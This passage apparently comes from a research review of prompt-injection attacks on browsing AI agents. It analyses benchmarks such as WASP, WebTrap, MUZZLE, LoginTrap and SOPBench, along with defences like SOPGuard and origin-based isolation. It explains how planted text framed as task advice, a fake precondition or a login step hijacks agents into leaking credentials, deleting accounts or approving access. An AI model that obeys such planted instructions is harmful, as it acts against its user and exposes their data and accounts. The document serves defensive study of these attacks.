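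| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 10 | 9% | 7.0% |

For the browser rows, "one attempt" is the average success rate over all attempts, and "observed" is the share of the 129 environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate every time, often by a lot. In the coding test, the actual rate was less than a quarter of the predicted one, even though the attacker could refine its attack over the 200 attempts, which should have pushed the rate above the prediction.

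The browser results for Opus 5 suggest why. A rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts is about 48 successes, all in 11 environments. About 43% of attempts worked in those 11, and none worked in the other 118. Repeating an attack gains the attacker nothing in environments where the model reliably resists it, and mostly produces a second success in the weak ones, where one was enough.

If attacks succeed on 40% of attempts in 10% of environments and never succeed in the rest, the average success rate is 4%. From that average, the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ predicts a 34% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The true figure is just under 10%, because ten attempts are enough to succeed in nearly all the weak environments but never succeed in the others. The formula is concave in $p$, so using an average $p$ gives too high an answer whenever the chances differ between environments and the attempts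 within each are independent.

The formula does fit the results for one recent model. Gray Swan recorded five successes in 7,124 runs with Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula predicts 1.0% after 15 attempts, which matches the figure Anthropic reports. But five successes are too few to show whether successes cluster.

Most of this evidence comes from one developer. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. Gray Swan's benchmark partly makes up for this because it covers several companies' models.

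### Why successive pages are different

The data don't show that the first formula exaggerates the risk of long browsing tasks, because they come from ten attempts in one environment rather than ten pages in a row.

A repeated test keeps the environment fixed, so a model that reliably resists the attack there will resist it on all ten attempts. An agent browsing the web meets a new page each time, and any of those pages may exploit a weakness. If each page were drawn at random from all hostile pages, the formula would be correct with the average $p$, however much the pages differed. In the simple case above, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 10% in a single environment but 34% when each attempt takes place in a randomly chosen environment, so an attacker gains more from varying the environment than from repeating attempts in the same one.

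Real chains fall somewhere between these cases. The pages differ, but their outcomes are more alike than independent draws would be, because the same model reads them with the same task and safeguards, and several may come from one author using one technique. The tests also start each attempt with a clean interaction history, whereas an agent on its tenth page still has the previous nine in its context. A failed injection might make the agent more likely to resist later ones, or it might leave text behind that makes a later page more convincing. Experiments that vary how far into a task the attack appears are a better way to measure these effects.

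The chance that at least one attack succeeds is no lower than the chance on the riskiest page and no higher than the sum of the chances on all pages, whether or not the pages are independent. For 20 pages at 1% each, it is between 1% and 20%. If the pages are independent, it is 18%, which is near the upper limit. If earlier pages make later ones more dangerous, the later pages each have more than a 1% chance, and both limits rise.

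It is safe to say that reading more pages within the same task doesn't reduce an agent's risk. Showing that the risk grows at the rate the formula gives would require evidence about pages read in sequence, which these benchmarks don't provide.

### Deflection and completion in WASP

The second formula has had less attention, but the *WASP* benchmark (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it mattered for agents at the time. The tests ran on working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and of a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could post issues or comments as an ordinary user but could not change the site itself. The user made a simple request, such as commenting on a post. The attacker's goals were harms that the agent could actually carry out in the test environment, including deleting a project, changing the account's email address and adding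 the attacker as a project owner.

The 84 tests paired each of 21 attacker goals with two user requests and two ways of delivering the attack. Each test began on a page that already contained the attack, which was injected text with instructions for the agent to go to another page and what to do there. The tests were therefore short navigation chains with at least one hop chosen by the attacker.

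Evtimov and colleagues measured the deflection rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent starts to follow the attacker at any step, and the completion rate, which is the share in which the attacker achieves the whole goal. Another language model judged deflection from the agent's reasoning and actions, and a program checked completion from the final state of the site. Across all models and set-ups, deflection ranged from 16% to 86% and completion from 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both, with 72 runs deflected and 14 completed. GPT-4o, with a system prompt that discouraged obeying web pages, was deflected in 19 runs and completed the attack in one.

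The researchers also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand to see what happened after the deflection. In nearly half of the attacks, its first action served the attacker. After that, it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often it got confused and clicked something irrelevant. They call this "security through incompetence" because the agent's inability to finish the attack stopped it.

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o is not a clean test of that idea, because the two ran in different software. GPT-4o's software kept no interaction history, while o1 could see a few earlier pages. When the attacker wrote the instruction as plain text on the first page, GPT-4o was deflected in 24% of runs but never completed the attack, presumably because it could no longer see the instruction after leaving that page. GPT-4o-mini is a better comparison because it ran in the same kind of software as o1. It was deflected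 in 54% of runs and also never completed the attack, while o1 completed it in 17%, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Under the product formula, this protection shrinks quickly as the model becomes more reliable at each step. About one in five of o1's deflected runs ended in a completed attack, which implies about 72% reliability per step if an attack took five further steps. If that reliability rose to 95% and the model were deflected just as often, the completion rate across all runs would rise from 17% to about 66%.

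### Whether incapacity still protects agents

The agents in WASP were poor at ordinary work. On standard web tasks with no attack present, o1 succeeded 21% of the time and GPT-4o between 14% and 19%. People would not delegate much to agents that fail this often, and any agent capable enough to be worth using can also complete an attacker's task.

By December 2025, the difficulty of completing many steps in a row was already giving less protection against long attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training an automated attacker against the company's own browser agent. The attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. An agent needs a success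 rate of about 99.3% per step to finish a 100-step plan even half the time, unless it can notice and repair its own mistakes. The result shows that long attacks had become possible but not that they were likely, because OpenAI did not publish a success rate and its attacker had advantages that an outsider lacks, including a simulator of the target and access to its hidden reasoning.

The 2026 browser tests also suggest that incompetence gives Opus 4.8 little protection against injection attacks. A program inside each environment checks whether the injection succeeded, so Anthropic's figures are closer to WASP's completion rates than to its deflection rates. Opus 4.8 completed 31.5% of the attacks it met, nearly twice the highest completion rate in WASP, though the attacks and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

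Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did much better in the same test, and inability probably doesn't explain the difference. In its September tests, Anthropic again found Sonnet 5 the most resistant in the browser without safeguards, with an attack success rate of 0.28%, compared with 2.64% for the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the successful attacks in Fable's runs hit older models that take over when a safety filter triggers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

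A user of a 2026 agent therefore depends on the model not being deflected, or on something outside the model stopping it afterwards. The number of steps in an attack protects users less than it did in 2025, when each extra step was an obstacle and a deflected agent would probably get lost. An agent that can complete a long legitimate task can also complete a long hostile one, unless it notices along the way that the steps no longer serve its user.

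## How earlier pages change the agent's later choices

The chance that an agent follows an attacker's instructions on a page depends on what it has already read and done, because both stay in its interaction history. If the agent acted on a planted comment a few pages ago, the history shows it heading to the attacker's page, and the model takes that into account when choosing its next action.

The dependence of later choices on earlier pages can matter more than the number of hops. If two injections each work 10% of the time and are independent, both work 1% of the time. If 70% of the agents that follow the first also follow the second, both work 7% of the time. An attacker can try to strengthen this dependence by making the planted text look like part of the user's task or by asking for something harmless first, and researchers have tested both methods.

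### Text that passes for part of the task

A model can reject an instruction because it contradicts the user's request. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this contradiction. The attacker, who can post comments or buy advertisements but can't see the agent's reasoning, writes text that reads as advice on the task the agent is already doing. The text recommends a site as a way to do the task better, rather than ordering the agent to visit it.

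The tests covered four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) and nine kinds of harm, including leaking passwords, stealing local files and posting in the user's name. In one attack, an agent running as a browser extension joined a video meeting with the camera on. It could do this because the user had earlier let that site use the camera. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. The approach worked especially well on open-ended requests such as "summarise the content", where the agent draws up its own list of steps and can add the attacker's. These were 2025 agents, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

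In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues at Princeton (2025) measured how much the framing contributes. They wrote the attacker's text directly into the agent's stored plan or memory instead of putting it on a web page. A real attacker might do this through poorly protected files on the user's machine, a cloud service that stores the agent's history, or a malicious browser extension. The experiment is useful for understanding navigation chains because it shows how an agent behaves once the attacker's idea is among its own notes, however it got there.

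The team tested two agents, both running mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use keeps a record of its past steps and uses it to choose the next one. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks and a separate component that carries them out in the browser. The users' tasks were 45 ordinary errands on real websites, and the attacker wanted the agent to send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site.

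Some injected steps were unrelated to the user's task, some shared its topic, and others formed a chain of reasons from the user's goal to the attacker's. In a recipe search, for example, the corrupted plan had the agent look for restaurants that serve the dish, then look for the user's address to find the nearest one, and then submit the address to the attacker's site. Against Browser-use, unrelated steps succeeded 19% of the time, steps on the same topic 31%, and chained steps 63%. Success rates were lower against Agent-E, at about 21% for steps on the same topic and 46% for chained steps.

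In a separate test of Agent-E on private data, the success rates for the three kinds were 0%, 35.6% (topic-only) and 53.3% (chained). Chaining raised the topic-only rate by 17.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. The paper's abstract gives this increase as 17.7%, without saying that it is in percentage points.

Planted steps that fitted the topic changed Agent-E's answers to opinion questions 94.7% of the time, but its answers to factual questions only 18.7% of the time. Choosing a link is probably more like answering an opinion question, because a page rarely contains a fact that proves the choice wrong.

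Patlan and colleagues also tested two prompt-based defences. One encloses web content in markers and tells the model to treat it as data, and the other adds safety rules to the system prompt. Without these defences, injections through web pages and injections into the plan both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The defences made attacks through web pages far less effective, but the chained steps still reached the 46% and 63% success rates given above. The markers help the model distrust text from a page, but a plan in the agent's own memory has no markers.

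An attacker who controls only web pages would first have to get the idea into the plan, a step these tests skipped. The team cites its earlier work on ElizaOS, a financial agent, where text planted in one conversation entered a shared memory and later redirected other users' cryptocurrency payments. That makes a similar attack on browsing agents plausible, but the 46% and 63% figures apply only after the attacker has corrupted the memory.

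### WebTrap's three pages

WebTrap (Liu et al., May 2026) tests the other approach, in which the attacker asks for something harmless first. All of the attacker's text reaches the agent through web pages. Existing test sites made this hard to study. Tasks on WebArena, for example, take about seven steps, and its pages contain so much unrelated material that it is hard to tell why an agent failed. Liu and colleagues therefore generated their own sites, where they could set the number of pages between the start and the answer.

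Each site has two parts, joined by a single link. The user area contains everything the user's task requires, and the restricted area contains only the pages for the attacker's goal. In one example, the user area is a travel site, and the user wants the exact title of the page where guests can ask for separate cooking utensils. The restricted area is a simplified GitLab, where the attacker wants the agent to create an access token and send it to an outside address. The answer to the user's question is 6, 8 or 10 clicks from the start, and each page has at most two onward links. The restricted area is the same for all three depths.

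A run meets the formal success condition only if the agent starts in the user area, enters the restricted area and completes the attacker's goal during that visit, then returns to the user area and finishes the user's task. The completion rates below count only the attacker's goal.

WebTrap plants up to three texts in this order: a harmless detour, a claimed precondition and the harmful request. The first is on the starting page, the second is about two-thirds of the way to the restricted area, and the third is on the page that links to that area. Another language model writes all three, using what is visible on each page.

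The main target was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The strongest baseline was a single block of injected text from WASP, whose attacker, unlike WebTrap's, knows what the user asked for. The table gives results for one attempt at each GitLab task.

| Task | Clicks to the answer | WebTrap deflection | WebTrap completion | Baseline completion | User's task done under WebTrap | User's task done with no attack |
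|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 75% | 50% | 29% | 92% | 100% |
| Medium | 8 | 88% | 58% | 25% | 42% | 92% |
| Long | 10 | 96% | 67% | 58% | 75% | 96% |

On long tasks, WebTrap succeeded only slightly more often than the baseline, with 16 successes to 14. But when the count includes all three tries at each task and a second set of attacks based on a Reddit-like forum, WebTrap achieved the attacker's goal in 57% of long runs, compared with 26% for the baseline.

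In 48% of those long runs, compared with 17% for the baseline, the agent achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's, so the user would have received a correct answer and might not have noticed the attack. At medium depth, WebTrap's rate fell to 24%, and about half of its successful attacks left the user without an answer. Liu and colleagues connect this to the agent's difficulty with medium tasks. But with no attack, the agent finished 22 of 24 medium tasks and 23 of 24 long ones, a difference that explains very little of the drop to 42%.

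The attack also worked in a simulated file system, where the agent had to find a sensitive file and email it to the attacker. WebTrap succeeded in 5 of 20 tasks on a single try, while the baselines succeeded in none. On the GitLab tasks, completion ranged from 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% with GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. These models all date from 2025, and the newer models that did well in Anthropic's browser tests weren't tested.

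The best evidence that early pages matter comes from removing one text at a time on the long tasks. Completion fell from 67% to 33% without the first text, even though that text contains no mention of the attacker's goal. Completion fell to 38% without the second text and to 13% without the third.

When the team removed the first text, only 8 of 24 agents started to follow the attacker, but only 3 finished the user's task. At least 13 agents therefore ignored the attacker and still failed at a task that they almost always complete when there is no attack. Removing a text must have disrupted the agents in some other way as well, so the drop in completion may not reflect only the value of the early pages.

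WebTrap's setup also favors the attacker, who knows the layout of the user area, including where the agent starts and which page links to the restricted area, and can write on pages along that route. This is realistic if the attacker owns the site or can post throughout a public forum, but less so if the user starts from an unrelated site. The user's instructions also forbid the agent from searching or typing an address, so it can't leave the area the attacker knows. An agent on the open web has more ways to miss the second and third texts.

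### Whether depth weakens judgement

Liu and colleagues argue that agents become easier to hijack as they go deeper, partly because they get worse at judging their own path. Completion rose with depth from 50% to 58% to 67%, or 12, 14 and 16 successes out of 24 tasks at each depth. If depth made no difference, a gap of at least four successes between the short and long tasks would still appear about 38% of the time.

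Results over three tries give the trend somewhat better support. WebTrap succeeded at least once on 16 short tasks, 20 medium ones and 22 long ones, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. If the tries were independent, WebTrap would succeed at least once on 96% of long tasks and 88% of short ones. The actual rate was close to that on long tasks, at 92%, but well below it on short tasks, at 67%. WebTrap failed all three tries on a third of the short tasks, which resembles the clustering in Anthropic's browser tests.

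Across all seven attacks tested on GitLab, single tries achieved the attacker's goal in 15% of short runs (6 clicks), 16% of medium runs (8 clicks) and 30% of long runs (10 clicks). Nearly all of the rise came between 8 and 10 clicks. If the agent's judgement declined steadily with each page, more of the rise should have come between 6 and 8. The questions and target pages also had to differ between depths, so something specific to the longest set could have caused the jump.

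In WebTrap, more attacks succeeded at greater depth, apparently because more agents started to follow the attacker. The number of these deflected agents rose from 18 to 21 to 23 as depth increased, while the share of them that finished the attack stayed at about two-thirds.

Agents in WebTrap's web runs also started serving the attacker early, on average between the fifth and sixth steps, before they could have finished even a short task. A decline in judgement that sets in after eight or ten pages is unlikely to explain most of these cases. A simpler possibility is that a longer task requires more decisions while the planted text is in the history, and each decision gives the agent another chance to act on it.

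To test the agent's judgement directly in the file system, the team gave it histories of steps at various depths, some leading towards the target and others down a wrong branch. The team then measured how often the agent continued along the path and how well it could tell whether the path was right. As depth increased, the agent became more likely to continue on both kinds of path, while its judgement got worse on correct paths but better on wrong ones.

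A general loss of judgement would have made the agent worse on both right and wrong paths. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement on wrong paths to the file names, which become more specific deeper in the tree and make a mistake easier to spot. They also observe that the agent doubts its path more as it goes deeper, whether or not the path is right. This doubt could lower accuracy on right paths and raise it on wrong ones without any change in the agent's ability to tell them apart. For example, an agent that randomly labels 30% of all paths as wrong will be correct about 70% of the right paths and 30% of the wrong ones. If it starts labelling 60% as wrong, still at random, it will be correct about 40% of the right paths and 60% of the wrong ones.

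The growing tendency to continue is better evidence that history affects later choices. These agents kept following their path even as they doubted it more. But the test took place in the file system, so the result may not carry over to web pages, where links and layouts offer different clues.

### What the defences did

The team ran WebTrap on the long GitLab tasks with five defences. Three add text to the agent's instructions, and the other two use a language model to remove suspicious passages before the agent reads the page. The figures are for one try.

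| Defence | Deflection | Completion | User's task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 67% | 75% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 92% | 29% | 58% |
| Warning repeated at every step | 92% | 13% | 58% |
| User's goal restated at every step | 100% | 13% | 50% |
| Passages removed from pages flagged as suspicious | 58% | 4% | 50% |
| Passages removed after checking every page | 38% | 4% | 58% |

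Liu and colleagues emphasise the loss of usefulness and conclude that most of the defences fail to restore the agent to normal operation. The loss is real, since the agent finished 96% of these tasks with no attack and no defence. But the defences also stopped most attacks. The weakest reduced the attacker's successes from 16 to 7, and the two filters reduced them to 1. With the defences, the agent finished 4 to 6 fewer of the 24 user tasks than it did under attack with no defence, a loss most users would accept to avoid having an access token stolen.

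The study measured the defences only while WebTrap was running, so it is unclear how much of the lost usefulness came from the defences and how much from the attack. The defences might be harder to justify if they reduced usefulness as much when there was no attack.

With the three text-based defences, nearly every agent still started to follow the attacker, but most stopped before finishing. Stopping partway helps when the harm comes at the end of a chain, as in WebTrap, but would help less if the harm occurred on the first hop.

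The defences had different effects in the file system. Both filters stopped every attack, but the agent also failed every user task, even with three tries, presumably because the filters removed material it needed to navigate. The warning in the system prompt raised the agent's success rate on user tasks from 40% to 65%, but barely reduced the attacker's successes, from 5 of 20 to 4 of 20.

Under the same warning, the measured deflection rate rose from 40% to 95%. Telling an agent to ignore planted text is unlikely to have made it so much more likely to follow that text. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus served as the agent, the filter and the judge of deflection in these tests, and the judge may have counted agents as deflected when they only discussed the planted text. The completion rates are more reliable because they depend on what the agent did.

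### Whether a deflected agent turns back

An agent that has started to follow an attacker can still return to the user's task. Syros and colleagues found large differences in how often this happens. Their program, MUZZLE, searches for attacks automatically. It runs an agent on a harmless task and ranks the parts of each page where an outsider could plant text. Then it puts a placeholder in the most promising spot, runs the task again and records everything in the model's input when the placeholder first appears. It tests candidate texts against that exact input and tries the best one in a full run. If the attack fails, MUZZLE uses the result to choose a new text or spot.

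MUZZLE fits the attack to the history the agent will have when it reaches the planted text. The attacker needs a copy of the agent only during the search, and must be able to read the messages between that copy and its model. Replies to existing posts worked best for planting the finished text, and any user can write them.

The paper reports 44 successful attacks in 100 runs. Three of them crossed from one application to another. In two of these, an agent browsing classified advertisements deleted a table from a company database. In the third, an agent handling software issues deleted the user's account on a forum.

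The researchers also replayed MUZZLE's successful attacks and compared them with a fixed text from WASP. MUZZLE's attacks worked in 87% of runs and the fixed text in 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE because it includes only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, but it still suggests that testing with a fixed text can make an agent look safer than it is.

In three attacks on a forum, the models differed in how often they completed the attack after being deflected. GPT-4.1 started to follow the attacker in 10 of 15 runs and completed the attack in all 10. Qwen3-VL-32B completed the attack in all 9 runs where it started. GPT-4o started in 12 runs but completed only 7, and it was most likely to stop when the action was irreversible, such as deleting an account.

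GPT-4o hesitated to follow direct, planted instructions to leak passwords, so MUZZLE presented a fake login page as a verification step needed to finish the user's task. GPT-4o entered the user's credentials there in 4 of 5 runs.

Guo and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale in LoginTrap, which tested 1,175 tasks on 80 cloned pages. On average across four models, 93% of agents clicked through to the false login page, and most of these then entered private data, which gives the 86% success rate mentioned earlier. On every page, at least one attack succeeded within nine attempts. Each run lasted at most five steps, so a single page can make a false requirement convincing without a long history, if logging in seems like a normal part of the task.

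In LoginTrap, too, the models differed most after they entered the attacker's path. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually filled in the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete, stopped early or went back to the user's task. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent that is better at finishing what it starts can be more dangerous once it has accepted a false step. The WASP results suggested something similar about the number of steps in an attack.

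An agent's software, as well as its model, affects how it responds to attacks. Syros and colleagues tested two agents, both running GPT-4o, on three attacks against a code repository. BrowserUse, which uses a single loop, started carrying out the attack in 11 of 15 runs and completed it in 3. Agent-E, which has a separate planner, started in 9 and completed it in 7. These numbers are small, but they seem to conflict with the Princeton results, in which Agent-E was the safer of the two.

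The results probably differ because the attacker's text entered the agent at different points. In the Princeton tests, the text was in the plan, where Agent-E's planner could compare it with the user's request and reject it. MUZZLE's text reached the component that operates the browser. That component reported to the planner only whether each step had succeeded, so the planner could not detect that the steps now served the attacker's goal.

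## How an agent carries data and account access between sites

An agent's interaction history holds the user's private data as well as any text an attacker has planted. If the agent reads a medical bill on one site, the bill is still in that history when it fills in a form on another. The agent may also be signed in to the user's accounts on every site it visits. The same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but it doesn't stop an agent from carrying data between sites.

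### What the same-origin policy covers

The same-origin policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. A script is a program that a web page runs in the browser. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page that loaded it, and labels the data on every page with that page's origin. When a script requests data, the browser compares the two labels and refuses unless the scheme, host name and port all match. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, work through some addresses. Suppose a script wants to read data from `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`. The result depends on the page that runs the script:

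| Page running the script | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Only the path | Allowed |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | Scheme, and so the default port | Refused |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | Host name | Refused |

The same-origin policy restricts what scripts can do, but not what users can do. A user can copy their address from a shop's page and paste it into a courier's form, and the browser allows this transfer between origins because the user chose to make it. An agent moves data the same way. It reads the shop's page, keeps the text in its history and types it into the courier's form. No script on one site requests data from the other, so the browser never compares their origins. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against attacks like the one they demonstrated on Comet.

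Some agents keep data for longer than one task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used test pages that mentioned animals a fictional Alice liked. Near the end of their experiments, they asked Comet for all the animals Alice liked, and it listed seven, citing past conversations and pages the user had visited. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also drew on chat history across tabs. This creates a risk even if no page contains an injection. For example, a fake banking site could leave a false phone number in the agent's memory, and the agent might give it to the user weeks later as the bank's. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe this attack but didn't carry it out.

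### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of a program misusing its rights for someone else. A company that rented out computer time let its compiler write to the directory where the compiler kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing file.

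Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed using a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a token that the user supplied, and the user had no token for the billing file.

A browsing agent is in the compiler's position when a Reddit comment tells it to open Gmail. The commenter has no right to read the mail, but the agent does, and Gmail receives what looks like an ordinary request from the signed-in user. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here because users rarely specify which rights a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three further differences: a model's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance, the authority passes through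 several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices, and one message asks for a payment. The agent forwards the request, without the read-only limit, to a second agent that handles finances. The payment tool then accepts a valid credential and can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

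*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a browser version of the problem. The user asks the agent to summarise an update on one site. An attacker has planted text there saying that the work is blocked until a review is complete, with a link to a consent page on a second site, where a service is requesting access. If the agent follows the link and approves the request, it grants access that the task never called for. The attacker steers the agent from one site to the other and uses the user's authority there. The agent doesn't have to copy any private data between the sites, so a defence that only looks for copied data would miss the attack.

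### Trail of Bits' trust zones

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports attacks on several products. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The report divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat, including the agent's working state; the servers of outside companies, mainly the one that runs the model; the sites the user visits, each a separate zone of private data; and the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages.

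Trail of Bits then sorts attacks by how data crosses between these zones:

| Class | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the chat | A planted document made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN | From the user's sites into the chat | A search for nearby restaurants gave personalised results, which revealed the user's city |
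| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat into the user's sites or browsing records | A page led the agent to open a sign-in link that silently logged the user in to the attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | From the chat to the internet | The agent built an address containing the user's name and opened it |

After the sign-in attack, the user types private information into an account they mistake for their own, where the attacker can read it. Unlike the other thefts, this attack initially takes nothing from the user's accounts.

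Attacks do more damage when they combine these classes. An injection alone can mislead the user. Adding CTX_OUT leaks the conversation, and adding CTX_IN leaks whatever is in the user's accounts. The Reddit attack on Comet used all four classes. The comment entered the chat, and the agent read the user's email address and one-time password, typed the address into a login page, and posted both the address and the password publicly.

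As a long-term solution, Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat. While the list was empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it could send requests only to that origin. With several, it could not send any requests, because nobody could tell which one had influenced the model.

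This would have stopped the Comet chain at its first hop. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible, but it would also stop an agent from opening a second shop's site after reading prices on the first. It would not stop attacks within a single site, which Trail of Bits also demonstrated. A malicious direct message on Instagram led an agent to collect contact names or snippets of other messages, which it could send back through Instagram's chat.

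### How often agents leak data in SOPBench

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, published in June 2026, to measure how often agents carry private data to a site where it doesn't belong. In each attack test, the user first asks the agent to do an ordinary task on a source page that contains private information. The user then takes the agent to a destination page on a different origin and gives it another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has planted an instruction on the destination page for the agent to include the private information in what it writes.

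The ten kinds of source page are shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment portals, document stores, health insurers and pharmacies. The five kinds of destination are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations generated with GPT-5.4, so the tests exposed no real user's data. The team tested five agentic browsers: the older research systems VisualWebArena and SeeAct, the open-source BrowserOS, and the commercial Comet and Atlas.

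The benchmark counts a run as a violation only if the text the agent writes to the destination exactly matches the data the attacker asked for. If the agent leaks half of the data or paraphrases it, the run counts as safe, so the benchmark understates how often agents leak data.

When BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 faced handwritten attacks, its violation rate depended much more on the destination of the data than on the source. Averaged over the ten sources, the rate was 98% for Google Forms, 54% for X, 45% for Discord and 20% for Reddit. Individual rates ranged from 3%, for recruitment data leaked to Reddit, to 100%, for nine of the ten kinds of data leaked to Google Forms. The rate was probably highest for Google Forms because the attacker controls the whole form and the user has asked the agent to fill it in, so a question about private data looks like part of the task. On Reddit, the attacker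 controls only a post or a comment.

The Reddit figure was also low because the attacker was weak. When Wang and colleagues had another model refine the planted text over repeated trials against the agent, the Reddit average rose from 20% to 54%, and the rate for recruitment data on Reddit rose from 3% to 49%. This stronger attack requires running the agent many times and reading its reasoning, which is easy with an open-source browser.

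The team had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so it ran each combination of source and destination only three times in each browser. Two leaks in three runs are compatible with a true leak rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so the results for a single combination are almost useless for estimating its leak rate. Across all 50 combinations, however, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, which is enough to show that it leaked often under these conditions, but not to identify the riskiest sites.

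BrowserOS also broke the policy without an attacker, but only when the destination page displayed the source page in an embedded frame. The user asked the agent to summarize the whole page and write the summary in a text box on that page. With all three models tested, the agent included the framed content every time. The request covered that content, though the user may not have known it came from another site. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted text, it never carried the private data across.

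### What SOPBench shows about attacker-chosen navigation

In every attack test in SOPBench, the user sent the agent to both sites. Because the attacker never chose which site the agent visited next, the benchmark tests only the last part of a navigation chain, when an agent that already holds private data reaches a page that requests it.

High leak rates at forms make a hop chosen by an attacker more dangerous. If an agent has read the user's insurance details during a legitimate task, an attacker only has to get it to open a form, and may need no further hops. But SOPBench doesn't measure how often an agent would follow the attacker's link to the form. If a hypothetical 10% of agents followed it and 98% of those gave up the data, the attack would succeed in just under 10% of runs. The 98% is an estimate from SOPBench, and it might not apply here, because an agent that arrived through a stranger's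 link could be more cautious than one whose user had asked it to fill in the form.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent would fetch data it doesn't yet have, such as the one-time password in the Comet chain. It counts only data the agent writes, so it leaves out harmful clicks, such as approving access on a consent page.

### How SOPGuard works

Wang and colleagues also built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

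1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin as its label.
2. When the model produces new text, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used, and gives the new text the labels of all of them. A total calculated from a bank statement and a shop's receipt would carry two labels.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard finds the labels of the text and compares them with that page's origin.
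4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a warning that names the origins involved. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

SOPGuard relies on the model's account of where new text came from. Giving the text the label of every site in the history would be simpler, but after an agent had visited two sites, almost anything it wrote would trigger a warning, even if it only used information from the current page.

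With SOPGuard, the violation rate fell to 0.00 both with and without an attacker. BrowserOS remained about as good at ordinary tasks. On Mind2Web, a general test of web agents, its score with GPT-5.4 fell from 0.328 to 0.324, well within the variation between runs. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with the average time on Mind2Web rising from 132 to 135 seconds. The additional model calls also cost money.

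### Whether the user refuses

The 0.00 result shows that SOPGuard prompted the user before every leak that SOPBench can detect, not that users would have refused the transfers. Wang and colleagues treat a transfer the user approves as a manual one, which the same-origin policy allows, so an attack stops counting as a violation if the user clicks "Approve", even though the attacker gets the data. How much SOPGuard protects people depends on how often they refuse, and the paper reports no test of this. If an unprotected agent would leak data in 98% of runs and users approved 30% of the warnings by mistake, 29% of runs would still end in a leak.

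Knowing the two origins should help users most when the combination makes no sense for the task, such as a pharmacy and a Reddit thread, and less when the transfer is plausible. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026) had agents check a discount on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine, a harmless task that needed both sites. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. Across all the harmless tasks that agents completed, it averaged only 0.22 prompts per task. Most tasks would therefore run without interruption, but many of the warnings users saw would be about transfers they wanted.

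SOPGuard labels the origin only of data the agent reads on web pages, so it also gives no warning about data the user supplied directly. In the dishwasher example, the user's name, address and login all came from the original request, so the agent could type them into the false booking form without a warning. LoginTrap tested the same weakness, and its agents gave away private details that came with the task.

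### Whether labels survive paraphrase

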